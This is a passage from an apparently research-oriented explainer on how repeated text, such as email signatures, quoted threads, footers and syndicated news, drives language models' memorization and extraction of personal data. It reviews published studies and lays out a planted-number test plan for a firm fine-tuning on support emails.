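| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits matter most at one copy, because most customers' details appear only once. If 10,000 customers had each given the firm a phone number once, a result of 0 out of 200 would still allow for about 150 extractable numbers.

Three runs with different seeds on the same 150 records give less information than one run on 450 records, because a record that is hard to extract in one run is likely to be hard in the next. In three runs, Gemma-3 produced none of the 150 records that had five copies in its fine-tuning data. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the extraction rate of 0.7% if all 450 tests count as independent, and a more cautious 2% if only the records do.

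The firm needs fewer passages on the steep part of the curve. The standard error of a rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so with 50 passages and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually be within 14 percentage points of the true rate. That is precise enough to detect the rise in LLaMA's rate from 16% to 64%. The firm would need about 400 passages at each level to distinguish 40% from 50% reliably.

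The choice of seed and the choice of records are separate sources of error. At ten copies, LLaMA's extraction rate had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across the three runs, and the choice of 120 records adds a standard error of about 4.4 points. Every run tested the same records, so a published margin based only on seeds leaves out the error from choosing them.

For the firm, a workable plan might use made-up phone numbers in realistic emails, with most of the passages at the low counts:

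| Copies | Planted passages | Emails added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (controls) | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 |
| 32 | 50 | 1,600 |

The plan adds 3,900 emails to the firm's 20,000, and two fifths of the added emails come from the 50 passages with 32 copies. This much planted text could itself change the training, so the firm could remove the same number of ordinary emails to keep the length of the run fixed, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did. It should run the experiment on a separate copy of the model with at least three seeds, using the epochs, learning rate and batch size it intends to use for the real run.

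The doubling steps will show roughly where the extraction rate begins to rise. If the rate is 5% at eight copies and 80% at 16, a second round with passages at 10, 12 and 14 copies would locate the rise more precisely. If no passages can be extracted even at 32 copies, the firm still knows little about the refund customer, whose number has 40 copies, because Gemma-3's rate went from 8% to 62% between 20 and 50 copies.

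## Why the same count gives different results

The curves from planted phone numbers suggest that a number with 40 copies, like the refund customer's, has a 31% chance of coming out of one model and a more than 94% chance of coming out of each of two others. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned models on hospital letters and compared how often each name occurred in the letters with how often a model produced it. They concluded that frequency was a poor predictor of memorization. If this were true in general, the firm would gain little from counting repetitions.

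### Personal data in the inputs only

In the planted-passage experiments, the models learned to write the planted text. Szep and colleagues studied personal data that a model reads during fine-tuning but never has to write. Their main dataset was 26,306 German discharge letters from a Munich hospital. The model read a letter and wrote the plan for the patient's follow-up care. The researchers masked any personal data in the plans, so it appeared only in the inputs. They also had the model fill in a fixed set of fields from 2,553 pathology reports and sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents by type.

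Most tests used Llama 3.2 1B, trained for 10 to 25 epochs. The researchers gave it the 50 tokens before a name and let it write up to 25 more. In an easier version, the prompt also included the first letter of the name. A strict score counted only the right name, while a loose one counted any name in the dataset.

The conclusion about frequency comes from the easier prompt and the loose score. If a name occurs $x$ times in the training letters and the model produces it $y$ times, the best-fitting line is

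$$y=0.047x+1.124$$

On this line, a name that occurs 100 times appears about 5.8 times in the outputs, and a name that occurs once appears about 1.2 times. Individual names were scattered so widely around the line that the count explained less than 24% of the variation ($R^2=0.237$). Frequent names still tended to appear more often, with a correlation of about 0.49.

Much of this output may have been unrelated to the fine-tuning. In the run behind the result, the fine-tuned model produced 6,995 matching names, while the base model produced 9,638 under the same test, although the letters were private. A surname like Müller is common both in German hospital letters and on the web, and the loose score counts it wherever the model learned it.

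With the ordinary prompt and strict scoring, there were almost no correct answers to predict. Over five runs, the fine-tuned model gave the right name an average of 0.8 times per run, and the base model gave it once.

The studies also counted different things. A surgeon's name might occur in 300 letters, each time after different text, whereas Noor and colleagues repeated whole records, so the same words came before the same phone number each time. A name can therefore occur far more often than any one prefix and target appear together in training.

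Szep and colleagues also observed that personal data in the letters' headers was among the most frequent in the dataset, but the model memorized it only when they raised the learning rate about tenfold. They give no extraction figures for this, and they describe removing common headers from the data before training, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

### Which tokens carry loss

When training software computes the loss only on the output tokens, the loss for one example is

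$$L=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $O$ is the set of positions in the output. Input tokens enter this sum only as context. Training could still store a phone number from the input if knowing it helped the model predict the reply, but it rarely does. Szep and colleagues suggest something similar, that memorization depends more on a detail's context and its usefulness for the task than on its frequency.

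Their paper does not state whether training computed a loss on the inputs. If it did, the model was trained on the names directly, and the low extraction needs another explanation. If it did not, the results are consistent with the planted-passage experiments, because repeating a secret matters only when the model has to predict it. In either case, the results do not show that repetition is harmless in text the model learns to write.

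If the firm's software computes the loss only on agents' replies, the estimates of 31% to 94% do not apply to the refund customer, who gave his number in his own messages. The firm can measure the effect of this by planting made-up numbers, half in customers' emails and half in agents' replies, at the same copy counts.

### Language, prefix length and model size

In the synthetic financial documents, Szep and colleagues extracted personal data about three or four percentage points more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, with Dutch and French in between. The base model already gave 3,402 names correctly on this dataset, compared with 3,601 after fine-tuning, so the gap may mostly reflect how well the base model guesses names in each language.

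Extraction rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only a little after that. On the discharge letters, the base model sometimes did worse with a longer prefix.

The results on model size show why a test of the fine-tuned model alone can mislead. These are the numbers of names in the discharge letters that each model gave correctly after the ordinary 50-token prompt:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
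|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 |

Within each family, the larger models gave more correct names, but mostly before they had seen the letters. They may have guessed common names or copied some from earlier in the prompt. A tester who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that Gemma 3 12B had memorized 40 names from the letters, even though it could produce 51 without them.

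The count also varies widely by chance. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times, changing only the random seed. With the ordinary prompt and the loose score, the number of matches ranged from 376 to 2,925. Most of the comparisons between models rest on a single run each, so they cannot be used to rank model families.

### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues controlled how often specific texts appeared in pretraining, where the model learns to predict all the text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without these planted texts. The planted texts included book passages, recent Wikipedia articles, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, although some smaller datasets used fewer levels. They inserted each copy between two ordinary documents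 and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts to keep the counts accurate.

The rates depend heavily on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was clearly lower after four copies, but the share of passages for which the model reproduced a 100-token target exactly from a 50-token prefix began to rise only at 16 copies. On the biographies, the attacks that used the most surrounding text were close to 100% accurate after 16 copies, but some only had to pick the right detail from a list. For passages from little-known books in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership test based on loss had an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after 16 and 0.996 after 64.

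The models also reproduced details from the same biography at different rates, even though each detail had been repeated the same number of times. Each biography ended with a random 32-character identifier. The models could complete it when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the person's name. They gave email addresses correctly under every kind of prompt. In the sample biography, Dora Sloan's address is dora@gmail.com, so much of it can be guessed from her name.

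The refund customer's 40 messages all differ in wording. Another pair of Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the biographies instead of identical copies, gives some idea of how much that matters. When the 8B model had to choose a missing detail from a list with the rest of the biography in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. With only the name in the prompt, however, it did better at high counts than the model trained on identical copies. Varied wording may make a number easier to extract with a prompt that resembles none of the original messages.

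Planted text of one kind had little effect on how much the models memorized of another. Three more 1B models, each trained with only one kind of planted text, behaved like the model trained with all kinds. This does not settle Schwarzschild and colleagues' question about mixing high and low repetition counts, because the training data for each of these models still included both.

### Frequency relative to the size of the corpus

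The 500-billion-token corpus contained the same planted texts as the 100-billion-token corpus, with the same number of copies of each, but models trained on the larger corpus memorized them less on nearly every test. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

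If memorization depended only on relative frequency, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one. The experiment shows that memorization rises more slowly in the larger corpus, but not that the same effect takes exactly five times as many copies. It also doesn't separate relative frequency from spacing, because a larger corpus puts more training steps between copies. To isolate spacing, an experimenter would have to compare bunched copies with spread-out ones, keeping the number of copies, the length of the run and the position of the last copy the same.

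### Timing and forgetting

Six more 1B models received the planted text during only part of their training, two in either the first or second half and four in a single quarter. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the researchers found no sign in their tests that the finished model had memorized the text. The model that received all the copies in the last quarter memorized more than the one whose copies were spread over the whole run.

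In snapshots taken during training, memorization of text with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing, peaked at about the time of the last one, and then declined. The first-quarter model went through about 36,000 more updates without the text. After that, it showed no measurable memorization, even though it had trained on 256 copies packed four times as densely as in the ordinary run.

The four quarters had the same spacing, so the differences between them come from timing. A higher learning rate late in training cannot explain them, because the rate had dropped to about 25% of its peak or lower by the last quarter. But these tests set only a lower limit on what a model retains, so a more sensitive test might still detect the early text.

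### What carries over to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments have directly confirmed that more copies lead to more extraction. The effects of dilution and forgetting are still inferred from pretraining, and the firm's situation differs from Hubble's in ways that could change both effects.

One difference is how often the text appears relative to the size of the dataset. At 300 tokens per email, the refund customer's number appears once every 150,000 tokens in the firm's data. Hubble's most repeated texts appeared once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus, about 2,600 times less often. Adding 80,000 other emails to the firm's data would cut the number's relative frequency to a fifth, which might reduce memorization, but the frequency would still be hundreds of times higher than that of Hubble's most repeated texts.

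Forgetting is even less likely to help. With batches of 16, an epoch over the firm's emails takes 1,250 updates, and the number appears about once every 31 updates. If the software shuffles the data in every epoch, the last copy will usually come within a few dozen updates of the end. Fine-tuning is also the last stage of training, and in Hubble, text seen late in training was the most extractable. Forgetting would instead affect text that the base model saw long before the firm's fine-tuning began.

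### Why later checkpoints memorized more

Huang and colleagues ran injection experiments that fall between pretraining and fine-tuning. They started from versions of Pythia saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. The injected sequences were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after Pythia's data ended. Each sequence replaced one in every 50,000 training examples in some runs and one in every 10,000 in others.

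The researchers then measured the longest stretch that each model reproduced exactly, testing the 160-million-parameter model after 40 occurrences and the 2.8-billion-parameter model after 20. They chose the lower count for the larger model because it could already reproduce longer stretches after 20 occurrences than the smaller one could after 40. These counts are when they tested each model, not the minimum number of repetitions it needed.

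In both models, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. All checkpoints of a given model used the same learning rate, so the learning rate does not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues argue that a better language model has less to learn from a new passage because it already predicts much of the text.

They found support for this inside the smallest model. They examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences and compared the model that had memorized them with a control model trained on the same data without them. The control model already predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. For the others, the researchers copied internal activations from the first model into the control model as it processed the same prompt. This could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, when copying activations produced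 the next token, the control model's own weights could perform the rest of that layer's computation more than half the time. The first model therefore seems to have rebuilt the memorized text token by token, partly with abilities it had learned from other text, rather than storing it as one block that the researchers could move.

This result is compatible with Hubble, where longer training reduced memorization, because the two studies changed different things. Huang and colleagues kept the spacing of the copies fixed and changed how well trained the model was at the start, whereas Wei and colleagues spread the same number of copies over a longer run. In Hubble, this dilution evidently outweighed any effect of having a better model. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that moving to a better base model could increase memorization for the firm, even if its files and settings stay the same.

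Model size has a similar effect. At the same copy count, Hubble's 8B models memorized more than its 1B models on every test. The evidence that model family matters is weaker. Noor and colleagues found a tenfold difference between models of similar size, but much of it disappeared when they chose the training settings separately for each model.

### Predictable and unpredictable passages

Huang and colleagues found that shuffled text was harder to memorize than the original text, except at the 2.8-billion-parameter model's 10,000-step checkpoint. The gap was narrower when the sequences appeared more often. The loss on memorized shuffled sequences fell faster than the loss on the originals, but it started much higher, so it had further to fall before the model could reproduce the text.

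A random phone number resembles the shuffled text in this respect, and the legal footer resembles the original. If both appear equally often, the model should learn to complete the footer with less training, although the phone number has the advantage of being short.

A book's fame alone seems to affect memorization less than curves from natural data suggest. With copy counts controlled, Hubble's 1B models memorized passages from popular and little-known books about equally well, and the 8B models showed only a slight difference.

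### Learning rate and batch size

The size of a training step affects how much one presentation changes the model. If a passage $x$ is one of $m$ examples in a batch, its own contribution to a small step changes its loss by about

$$\Delta L(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{m}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)\rVert^2$$

Doubling the learning rate $\eta$, or halving the batch size, roughly doubles the effect of a single presentation of a text. This is only a guide, because it ignores the other examples in the batch and because most training software uses optimizers that rescale the steps. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased memorization at every checkpoint, and that a single presentation had less effect in a larger batch.

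A count of 40 at one learning rate is not equivalent to a count of 40 at another, so the firm's test with planted numbers has to use the same settings as the real run.

### Text the base model already held

Fine-tuning can also make text from earlier training easier to elicit. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced large parts of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the general effect and the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, but considers the headline figures of 85–90% of a book invalid because they add up matches as short as five words, some of which the model could have assembled from words in the prompt. Cooper also wanted the same measurement on books published after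 the models' training. Liu and colleagues report other controls, which put the rate expected by chance well below their results. But their breakdown by match length supports Cooper's concern about short matches. In the larger of their two main experiments, 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and about 6% were in matches of 50 or more.

This complicates the comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned one. If only the fine-tuned model completes the firm's legal footer, fine-tuning caused the change, but the footer's 18,000 copies may not be the reason. Training on the firm's other emails might have made the model more likely to produce legal wording that it had learned from the web.

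A third model can separate these explanations. The firm fine-tunes another copy of the base model on the same emails with the footer removed, much as Huang and colleagues trained their control models, and compares the probability of the footer in all three. The results might look like this:

| Model | Probability of the footer |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned without the footer | 0.20 |
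| Fine-tuned with the footer | 0.90 |

In this made-up case, the other emails account for the rise from 2% to 20%, and the footer's own copies account for the rise from 20% to 90%. If the model fine-tuned without the footer had also reached 90%, removing the footer from the training files would not have lowered that figure.

The firm can avoid a separate run for every passage by dividing its repeated passages at random into two halves and fine-tuning two models, leaving a different half out of each model's training data. Each passage then has one model that was trained on it and one that was not. Near-duplicates have to go in the same half as the original. The firm needs several seeds here too, because the results of Szep and colleagues varied so much between runs.

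Auditors should test the base model first because this requires no training. They should also report its results, not just the change after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can reduce the number of matches. In the discharge letters, the base Llama 3.2 1B gave 775 postcodes correctly and the fine-tuned version only 30. An audit that reported only the change would have recorded an improvement in privacy, although the base model had never trained on the letters.

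## Repeated text in email collections

When one of the firm's agents answers a customer, her email program copies the customer's message below her reply. If he writes back, his program includes the whole exchange, so three emails now contain his first message. Much of the repetition in a mailbox comes from this quoting, and someone reading the emails one at a time would hardly notice it.

### How email repeats itself

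Suppose every reply in a thread of $n$ messages quotes everything before it. The first message then appears $n$ times, the second $n-1$ times and the last one once, so the thread contains

$$n+(n-1)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

message texts. A thread of five emails contains 15. If the agent wrote the first, third and fifth, her signature appears $5+3+1=9$ times, although she sent only three emails.

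Forwarding repeats text in the same way, but it also sends the chain to new people, who may start their own threads from it. A mailing list sends one text to many people, and a subscription may send the same text every day with only the figures changed. If a company collects several employees' mailboxes, it gets the sender's copy of a message and each recipient's copy. Some email programs also file one message in several folders. These effects multiply, so if the firm exports both the agent's mailbox and a shared inbox that receives the same thread, her nine signatures become 18.

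Email programs often change quoted text slightly by moving line breaks and adding marks at the start of lines, so many of the extra copies are near-duplicates. Signatures vary less. The words just before the phone number, such as a name, a job title, or "Direct line", are usually the same every time, so each copy trains the model on the same prefix and target.

### The Enron collection

Most research on leaks from email uses the Enron collection, which US energy regulators released in 2003 while investigating the company. Researchers have few alternatives because businesses rarely publish their internal email. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) still uses Enron for fine-tuning, along with about 174,000 emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. Styler (2011), in *The EnronSent Corpus*,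 points out that the regulators released all the email in the company's database, so most of the people in it probably had nothing to do with the company's wrongdoing.

In the first description of the collection, *The Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang (2004) counted 619,446 messages from 158 users. They removed software-created folders such as "all documents", many of which held second copies of messages from other folders, which left 200,399 messages. About 62% of those belonged to a thread of at least two messages. The largest thread, in the deleted items of Enron's former chairman Ken Lay, consisted of 1,124 almost identical emails demanding that he donate the proceeds of his stock sales.

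Several versions of the collection are now in use, and they differ greatly in how often they repeat a message. Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft (2017), in *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?*, counted the emails and the distinct contents in four of them. The last column follows from their figures:

| Version | Emails | Distinct contents | Emails per distinct content |
|---|---|---|---|
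| Carnegie Mellon release | 517,424 | 242,944 | 2.1 |
| Shetty and Adibi's cleaned version | 252,759 | 212,326 | 1.2 |
| EDRM version 1 | 697,079 | 155,431 | 4.5 |
| EDRM version 2 | 1,234,387 | 242,800 | 5.1 |

Two research groups could both fine-tune a model "on Enron", with one showing its model an average message about four times as often as the other. EDRM, an organisation that sets standards for handling electronic evidence, also added its own copyright notice to the emails as another repeated footer.

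Removing whole duplicates takes out much of the repetition. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) began with 517,401 emails and used MinHash to remove near-duplicates, leaving 228,098. It then deleted every email whose full text appeared inside another, as happens in threads, leaving 192,759. The first step probably missed some near-duplicates because it compared MinHash signatures in nine groups of 27 numbers. By the formula given earlier, a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.9, the paper's cut-off, had only about a 42% chance of becoming a candidate. Neither step removes a phone number that appears in the signature blocks of 200 otherwise different emails.

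Personal details are especially repetitive in email collections. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) describes a typical Enron email as a greeting, the content and a footer with the sender's contact details. In a sample of about 123,000 Enron emails, each personal detail occurred 11.68 times on average, compared with 5.53 times in a collection of health reviews. The Enron figure mostly reflects people's names, so it isn't an estimate for phone numbers.

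Counts of email addresses also need care, because some frequent addresses may not belong to anyone. According to the Library of Congress's record of the *Enron Email Dataset* (2015), the people who prepared the collection changed invalid addresses to the form user@enron.com where they could, and used no_address@enron.com when an email named no recipient.

### Base models that have already seen Enron

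The Enron emails are also part of The Pile, the public corpus used to train several of the models in earlier sections. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of the Enron part as 0.88 GiB and the average document as 1.78 KiB. That works out to about 518,000 documents, so the corpus evidently includes the duplicates. It also gives the emails double weight, so one pass over The Pile contains two passes over Enron. With 2.1 emails per distinct content, a model trained for one pass has been trained on an average Enron message about four times before fine-tuning.

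*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao among the models trained on the corpus. The Pythia models were also trained on it. If a researcher fine-tunes GPT-Neo on the Enron emails and extracts a phone number, the model may have already learned the number from the Pile during pretraining. Outsiders can't rule out the same problem with Llama and Qwen models, because the emails have been public for more than twenty years and Meta and Alibaba have not published the models' training data.

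Fine-tuning adds to the leakage caused by pretraining. *PII-Scope* (2024) reports attacks on Pythia 6.9B, whose pretraining data included the Enron emails, and on a version fine-tuned on those emails. The attacks extracted personal details from the fine-tuned version at a higher rate. Repeated queries raised the extraction rate as much as fourfold, so tests with a single query understated the leakage.

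The firm's position is simpler in this respect. Its support emails were never public, so the base model has probably not seen them.

### Addresses and phone numbers from models trained on The Pile

Because The Pile is public, researchers can check whether an email address that a model produces was in its training data and how often it appeared there. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, did this for seven Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original Enron emails and in The Pile's version.

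They gave each model 5,000 general prompts per run and searched the outputs for anything on the list, rather than testing each address with its own prompt. The prompts in a run were either blank email headers, sentences that invite an address, or the first twelve words of real training emails. Running each kind of prompt with three random seeds on each of the seven models produced 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

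With the inviting sentences, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were on the list. Blank headers worked much better. From an empty header, GPT-J produced an average of 374 real addresses per run, nearly as many as the 413 it produced from the openings of real emails. An attacker therefore needed to know almost nothing about the training data to extract email addresses.

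Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the addresses and numbers by how often each occurred in the training data and counted those that turned up in at least one run:

| Occurrences | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
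| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The rates stay low up to 13 occurrences and then rise steeply. Addresses with 14 or more occurrences make up 20% of the list and 83% of those recovered. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that signatures are one source of the high counts, because every message and quoted reply includes another copy.

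They put the rate in the top group at 160 times the rate for addresses that occur once, but that ratio is based on only three recovered addresses. For all addresses with up to five occurrences, the models produced 128 of 40,843, or 0.3%, which makes the ratio about 86. The top group also has no upper limit. Some of its addresses may occur thousands of times, so 27% is not the rate at 50 occurrences.

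Pooling the runs raises the totals, since a value counts as recovered if it appears even once in 315,000 outputs from seven models. The best single setting, GPT-J prompted with the openings of real emails, produced about 0.5% of the listed addresses per run, compared with 2.1% for all the runs together. The table therefore shows how recovery changes with repetition but does not give the risk for any one model.

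A model can also produce a real address without having memorized it. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model that has learned this pattern may combine it with a common name and match a real address. Makhlouf and colleagues count this as a leak because it still exposes a real person's contact details. Something similar might explain why rare phone numbers came out more often than rare addresses. Phone numbers within a company often share all but their last few digits, so a model that generates many numbers with the same beginning will sometimes produce a real one. Checking the output against a list of unused numbers with the same beginnings would have shown how often this happens.

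### Fine-tuning on emails with phone numbers

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, put Enron emails into fine-tuning data and controlled the number of copies. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a phone number with 14,500 others. Of the 2,000, 1,000 appeared once, 250 twice, 250 three times, 250 four times and 250 five times.

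They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B on this data for three epochs, using LoRA. They then prompted each model with the text that came before the phone number. With greedy decoding, an extraction counted only if every digit was right:

| Copies | Presentations | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
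| 5 | 15 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The small dip for Llama at four copies could be due to chance, given groups of 250. When Al Sahili and colleagues ranked the generated numbers by the probability the model assigned to them, a correct number ranked above a wrong one about 91% of the time. Someone with access to those probabilities could therefore discard many of the wrong numbers without dialling any of them.

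A rate of 33.5% after one copy is surprisingly high. Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA for three epochs, but it reproduced none of their planted details after one copy and only 16% after five. Differences in the learning rate, the amount of other data and the form of the records may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that many of the Enron numbers had more than one copy.

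Al Sahili and colleagues counted copies of each test email, but the phone number in it may also occur in other emails. In Makhlouf and colleagues' list, only 2% of Enron phone numbers occur once. The 16,500 emails in the fine-tuning data are about 3% of the Carnegie Mellon release. If they were a random sample of it, a number that occurs 46 times in the release would occur about one and a half times in the sample on average, in addition to appearing in its own test email. A number could also appear in the prompt, for example in a quoted message above the signature. Al Sahili and colleagues do not report checking for either problem or testing the models before fine-tuning.

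The shape of the curve fits this explanation. Between one and five copies, Llama's log-odds of extraction rise by about 0.7 per doubling, compared with about 2.3 for the same model in the planted-detail experiment. If a group labelled "one copy" actually includes numbers that appear one, three and ten times, the curve will start high and rise slowly, much as mixing easy and hard passages flattens a curve. Confirming this would require searching the fine-tuning files for each number.

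### Why leakage starts at different counts

In the models trained on The Pile, recovery hardly rises until a value has occurred about 14 times. In the fine-tuned models, a third or more of the numbers can be recovered after a nominal single copy. The two studies tested recovery differently. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the model the exact text before each number, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues mostly looked for values that appeared in the model's output. A fine-tuning email also has the same words before the number in every copy, while an address that occurs 13 times in The Pile may follow different text each time. But the difference in testing can't fully explain the gap, because the Pythia model in *PII-Scope* leaked more after fine-tuning than before.

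The number of presentations does not explain the gap either. Five copies over three epochs make 15 presentations. Because The Pile repeats Enron, 13 copies make 26 presentations in one pass, and the recovery rate is still only 0.7% for addresses and 3% for phone numbers. (Makhlouf and colleagues do not state whether their counts already include the second pass. If they do, the figure is 13, close to the 15 in fine-tuning.)

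The size of the training data differs far more. Al Sahili and colleagues' emails were about 200 tokens long, and with the repeated copies there were 19,000 of them per epoch, or 3.8 million tokens. One pass over The Pile is roughly 400 billion tokens. Recency differs with it, because the creators of The Pile shuffled documents from all its sources together. If $n$ presentations fall at random points in a run of $T$ tokens, the model will on average train on another $T/(n+1)$ tokens after the last one. The comparison looks like this:

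| | One copy, fine-tuning | One copy, The Pile | 50 copies, The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Tokens per presentation | 3.8 million | 200 billion | 4 billion |
| Average amount of text after the last presentation | 1.9 million tokens | 130 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens |

Even a value with 50 copies in The Pile is about a thousand times rarer, relative to the other text, than a value with one copy in the fine-tuning data. The last row also shows that repetition and recency are correlated in shuffled data, since a value with many copies is likely to have one near the end. Part of the steep rise after 14 occurrences may therefore come from how recently the model was trained on the value.

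Neither study measured recency, so its share of the gap is inferred from the Hubble models, which showed no measurable memorization of text they had seen only early in training. Relative frequency and recency also change together here, so these results can't separate their effects. The distinction makes little practical difference to the firm. Because it is fine-tuning on a few million tokens as the last stage of training, it should not rely on results from The Pile to treat 13 copies as safe.

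### Counting one email

Suppose a customer wants to return an exercise bike and explains in his first message that he has had a heart operation. A part-time agent replies and offers a refund of £340. His reply quotes the customer's explanation and ends with his own signature, which gives his mobile number, and the firm's legal footer. The email is 300 tokens long, and its parts have very different copy counts:

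| Part | Length in tokens | Copy count | Presentations over three epochs | Text just before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, with the refund offer | 120 | 1 | 3 | The customer's name |
| Quoted paragraph about the operation | 80 | 6 | 18 | A line with the customer's name and a date |
| Signature with the mobile number | 30 | 40 | 120 | "Kind regards" |
| Legal footer | 70 | 18,000 | 54,000 | The end of a signature |

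The quoted paragraph occurs six times because the thread had six messages. Of the signature's 40 copies, 28 are at the end of the agent's own emails and 12 are inside chains that other people quoted. The footer is in every message the firm sends.

A search for duplicate emails would give this one a copy count of 1. Averaging the copy counts of its tokens would give about 4,200, almost all of it from the footer. The firm can't learn from either figure how often the mobile number or the operation is repeated, so it needs a separate count for each part of the email and each private detail within it.

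The refund offer is the only text the agent typed for this email, and it is the least repeated part. The model is most likely to reproduce details from the text his email program added. His mobile number appears 40 times, and a stranger who knows his name and the firm's signature format could write a good prompt to extract it. If the firm's footer, the most repeated text in the collection, also gave a complaints manager's name and direct line, her private number would appear 18,000 times.

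Quoting can also undo the protection that comes from computing the loss only on agents' replies. The customer's paragraph was part of the input when he first sent it, but the agent's email quotes it below the reply. If the training software treats that whole email as output, the model learns to write the paragraph. Similarly, if agents answered 30 of the refund customer's 40 messages with his text quoted underneath, the model trains on writing his number 30 times per epoch. The firm can check for this by printing a few training examples and marking the tokens on which the software computes a loss.

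## Repeated text in news and boilerplate

Repetition in news comes mainly from publishers that buy or share stories, whereas most of the repetition in the firm's mailbox comes from software that quotes earlier messages. Each publisher may edit its copy of a story, so a collection of articles from many sites can contain few identical documents but a great many nearly identical ones.

### How one story becomes many documents

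*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how text came to be repeated across American newspapers in the twentieth century. News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) sent out stories by their own reporters and by member newspapers. Agency staff edited a story when it arrived, one of the AP's roughly 100 local bureaus could edit it again, and each local paper could shorten it to fit the page. Syndicates similarly sold columns to many papers.

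When 40 news sites carry the same agency story about a factory fire, a search for identical documents may find none, because the sites edit the story differently. One might open with the name of the town and another with "(AP)", a third might add a paragraph by its own reporter, and several might publish an evening version with an updated injury count. If most sites shorten the story from the end, the opening paragraph could have 40 copies and the closing one only 12, so a single copy count for the article would be wrong for most of its text. A stock phrase such as "spoke on condition of anonymity" has far more copies than either paragraph because it also occurs in unrelated stories.

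Tools built for other purposes may miss some of this repetition. *Newswire* (2024), a database of a century of American news agency stories, treats an update on an unfolding event as a separate article, even when much of the wording is the same. That makes sense for historians, but training a model on both versions means training it on the shared paragraphs twice.

### Duplicates in RealNews and C4

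Lee and colleagues measured the repetition in RealNews, a collection of articles from news sites, and C4, a much larger collection of web pages of all kinds:

| | RealNews | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 31 million | 360 million |
| Documents with a near-duplicate | 13.63% | 3.04% |
| Tokens in a repeated 50-token passage | 19.4% | 7.18% |

These duplicates remained after the creators of both collections had tried to remove them. RealNews's creators dropped any article whose first 100 characters matched another's, so reprints with different openings stayed in. In another news dataset, Lee and colleagues found two copies of a story that differed only in that one began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

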